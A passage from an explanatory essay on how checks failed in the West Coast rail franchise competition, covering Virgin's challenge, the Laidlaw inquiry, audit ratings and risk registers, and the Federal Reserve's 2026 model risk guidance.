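Virgin was not impartial, since it stood to lose the franchise, but this also gave it the strongest incentive to find errors. It wrote repeatedly to the department and sent a critical report from a corporate finance firm, Europa Partners. One official reviewed that report and found no significant new issues. The department checked its own calculations properly only when Virgin's lawsuit made it do so, and it found the inflation mistake about a month after Virgin went to court.

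The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It keeps the principle of effective challenge, but regulators expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), one of the three agencies that issued the guidance said that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it. A bank's internal critics will therefore depend on its management for their influence.

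### Does it only produce paperwork?

Critics of such systems argue that people learn to produce evidence of checking instead of checking, and the West Coast case supports their argument. Two internal audits of the department's rail committees gave them a "substantial" rating, meaning that the system worked well with minor weaknesses, even though the auditors had found confused approval routes. On 18 July, three weeks after the officials had overruled the calculation, the government's Major Projects Authority gave the competition a green rating in a three-day review that had not been designed to check the modelling.

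The project team also kept a risk register, which it updated monthly from October 2010. The team first included the loans on 22 June 2012, as a risk that bidders might refuse to provide them. Laidlaw found no sign that the team had considered earlier that it might lack a suitable tool or miscalculate the loans. The department's auditors had wanted to examine the competition, but managers cited the other reviews and steered them towards a study of lessons learned after the competition ended. The National Audit Office concluded that senior managers took too much comfort from reviews with a limited scope.

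The objection holds for ratings, but it is not a reason for departments to write less down. Laidlaw used the written guidance to show that officials had departed from it, and the two surviving versions of the July paper to show how the explanation changed. Where records were missing, as with the reviews of the model and much of the June meeting, he had to rely on people's conflicting memories.

It matters which documents reach the person making the decision. Macpherson wanted ministers to receive a summary of a model's checks and main assumptions. Under that rule, a minister might have read that colleagues had reviewed the model and that it used an elasticity of 1.4, without knowing how much depended on that number. She also needed to see the size of the loan at an elasticity of 1.8, and the £252 million figure beside the £190 million one.
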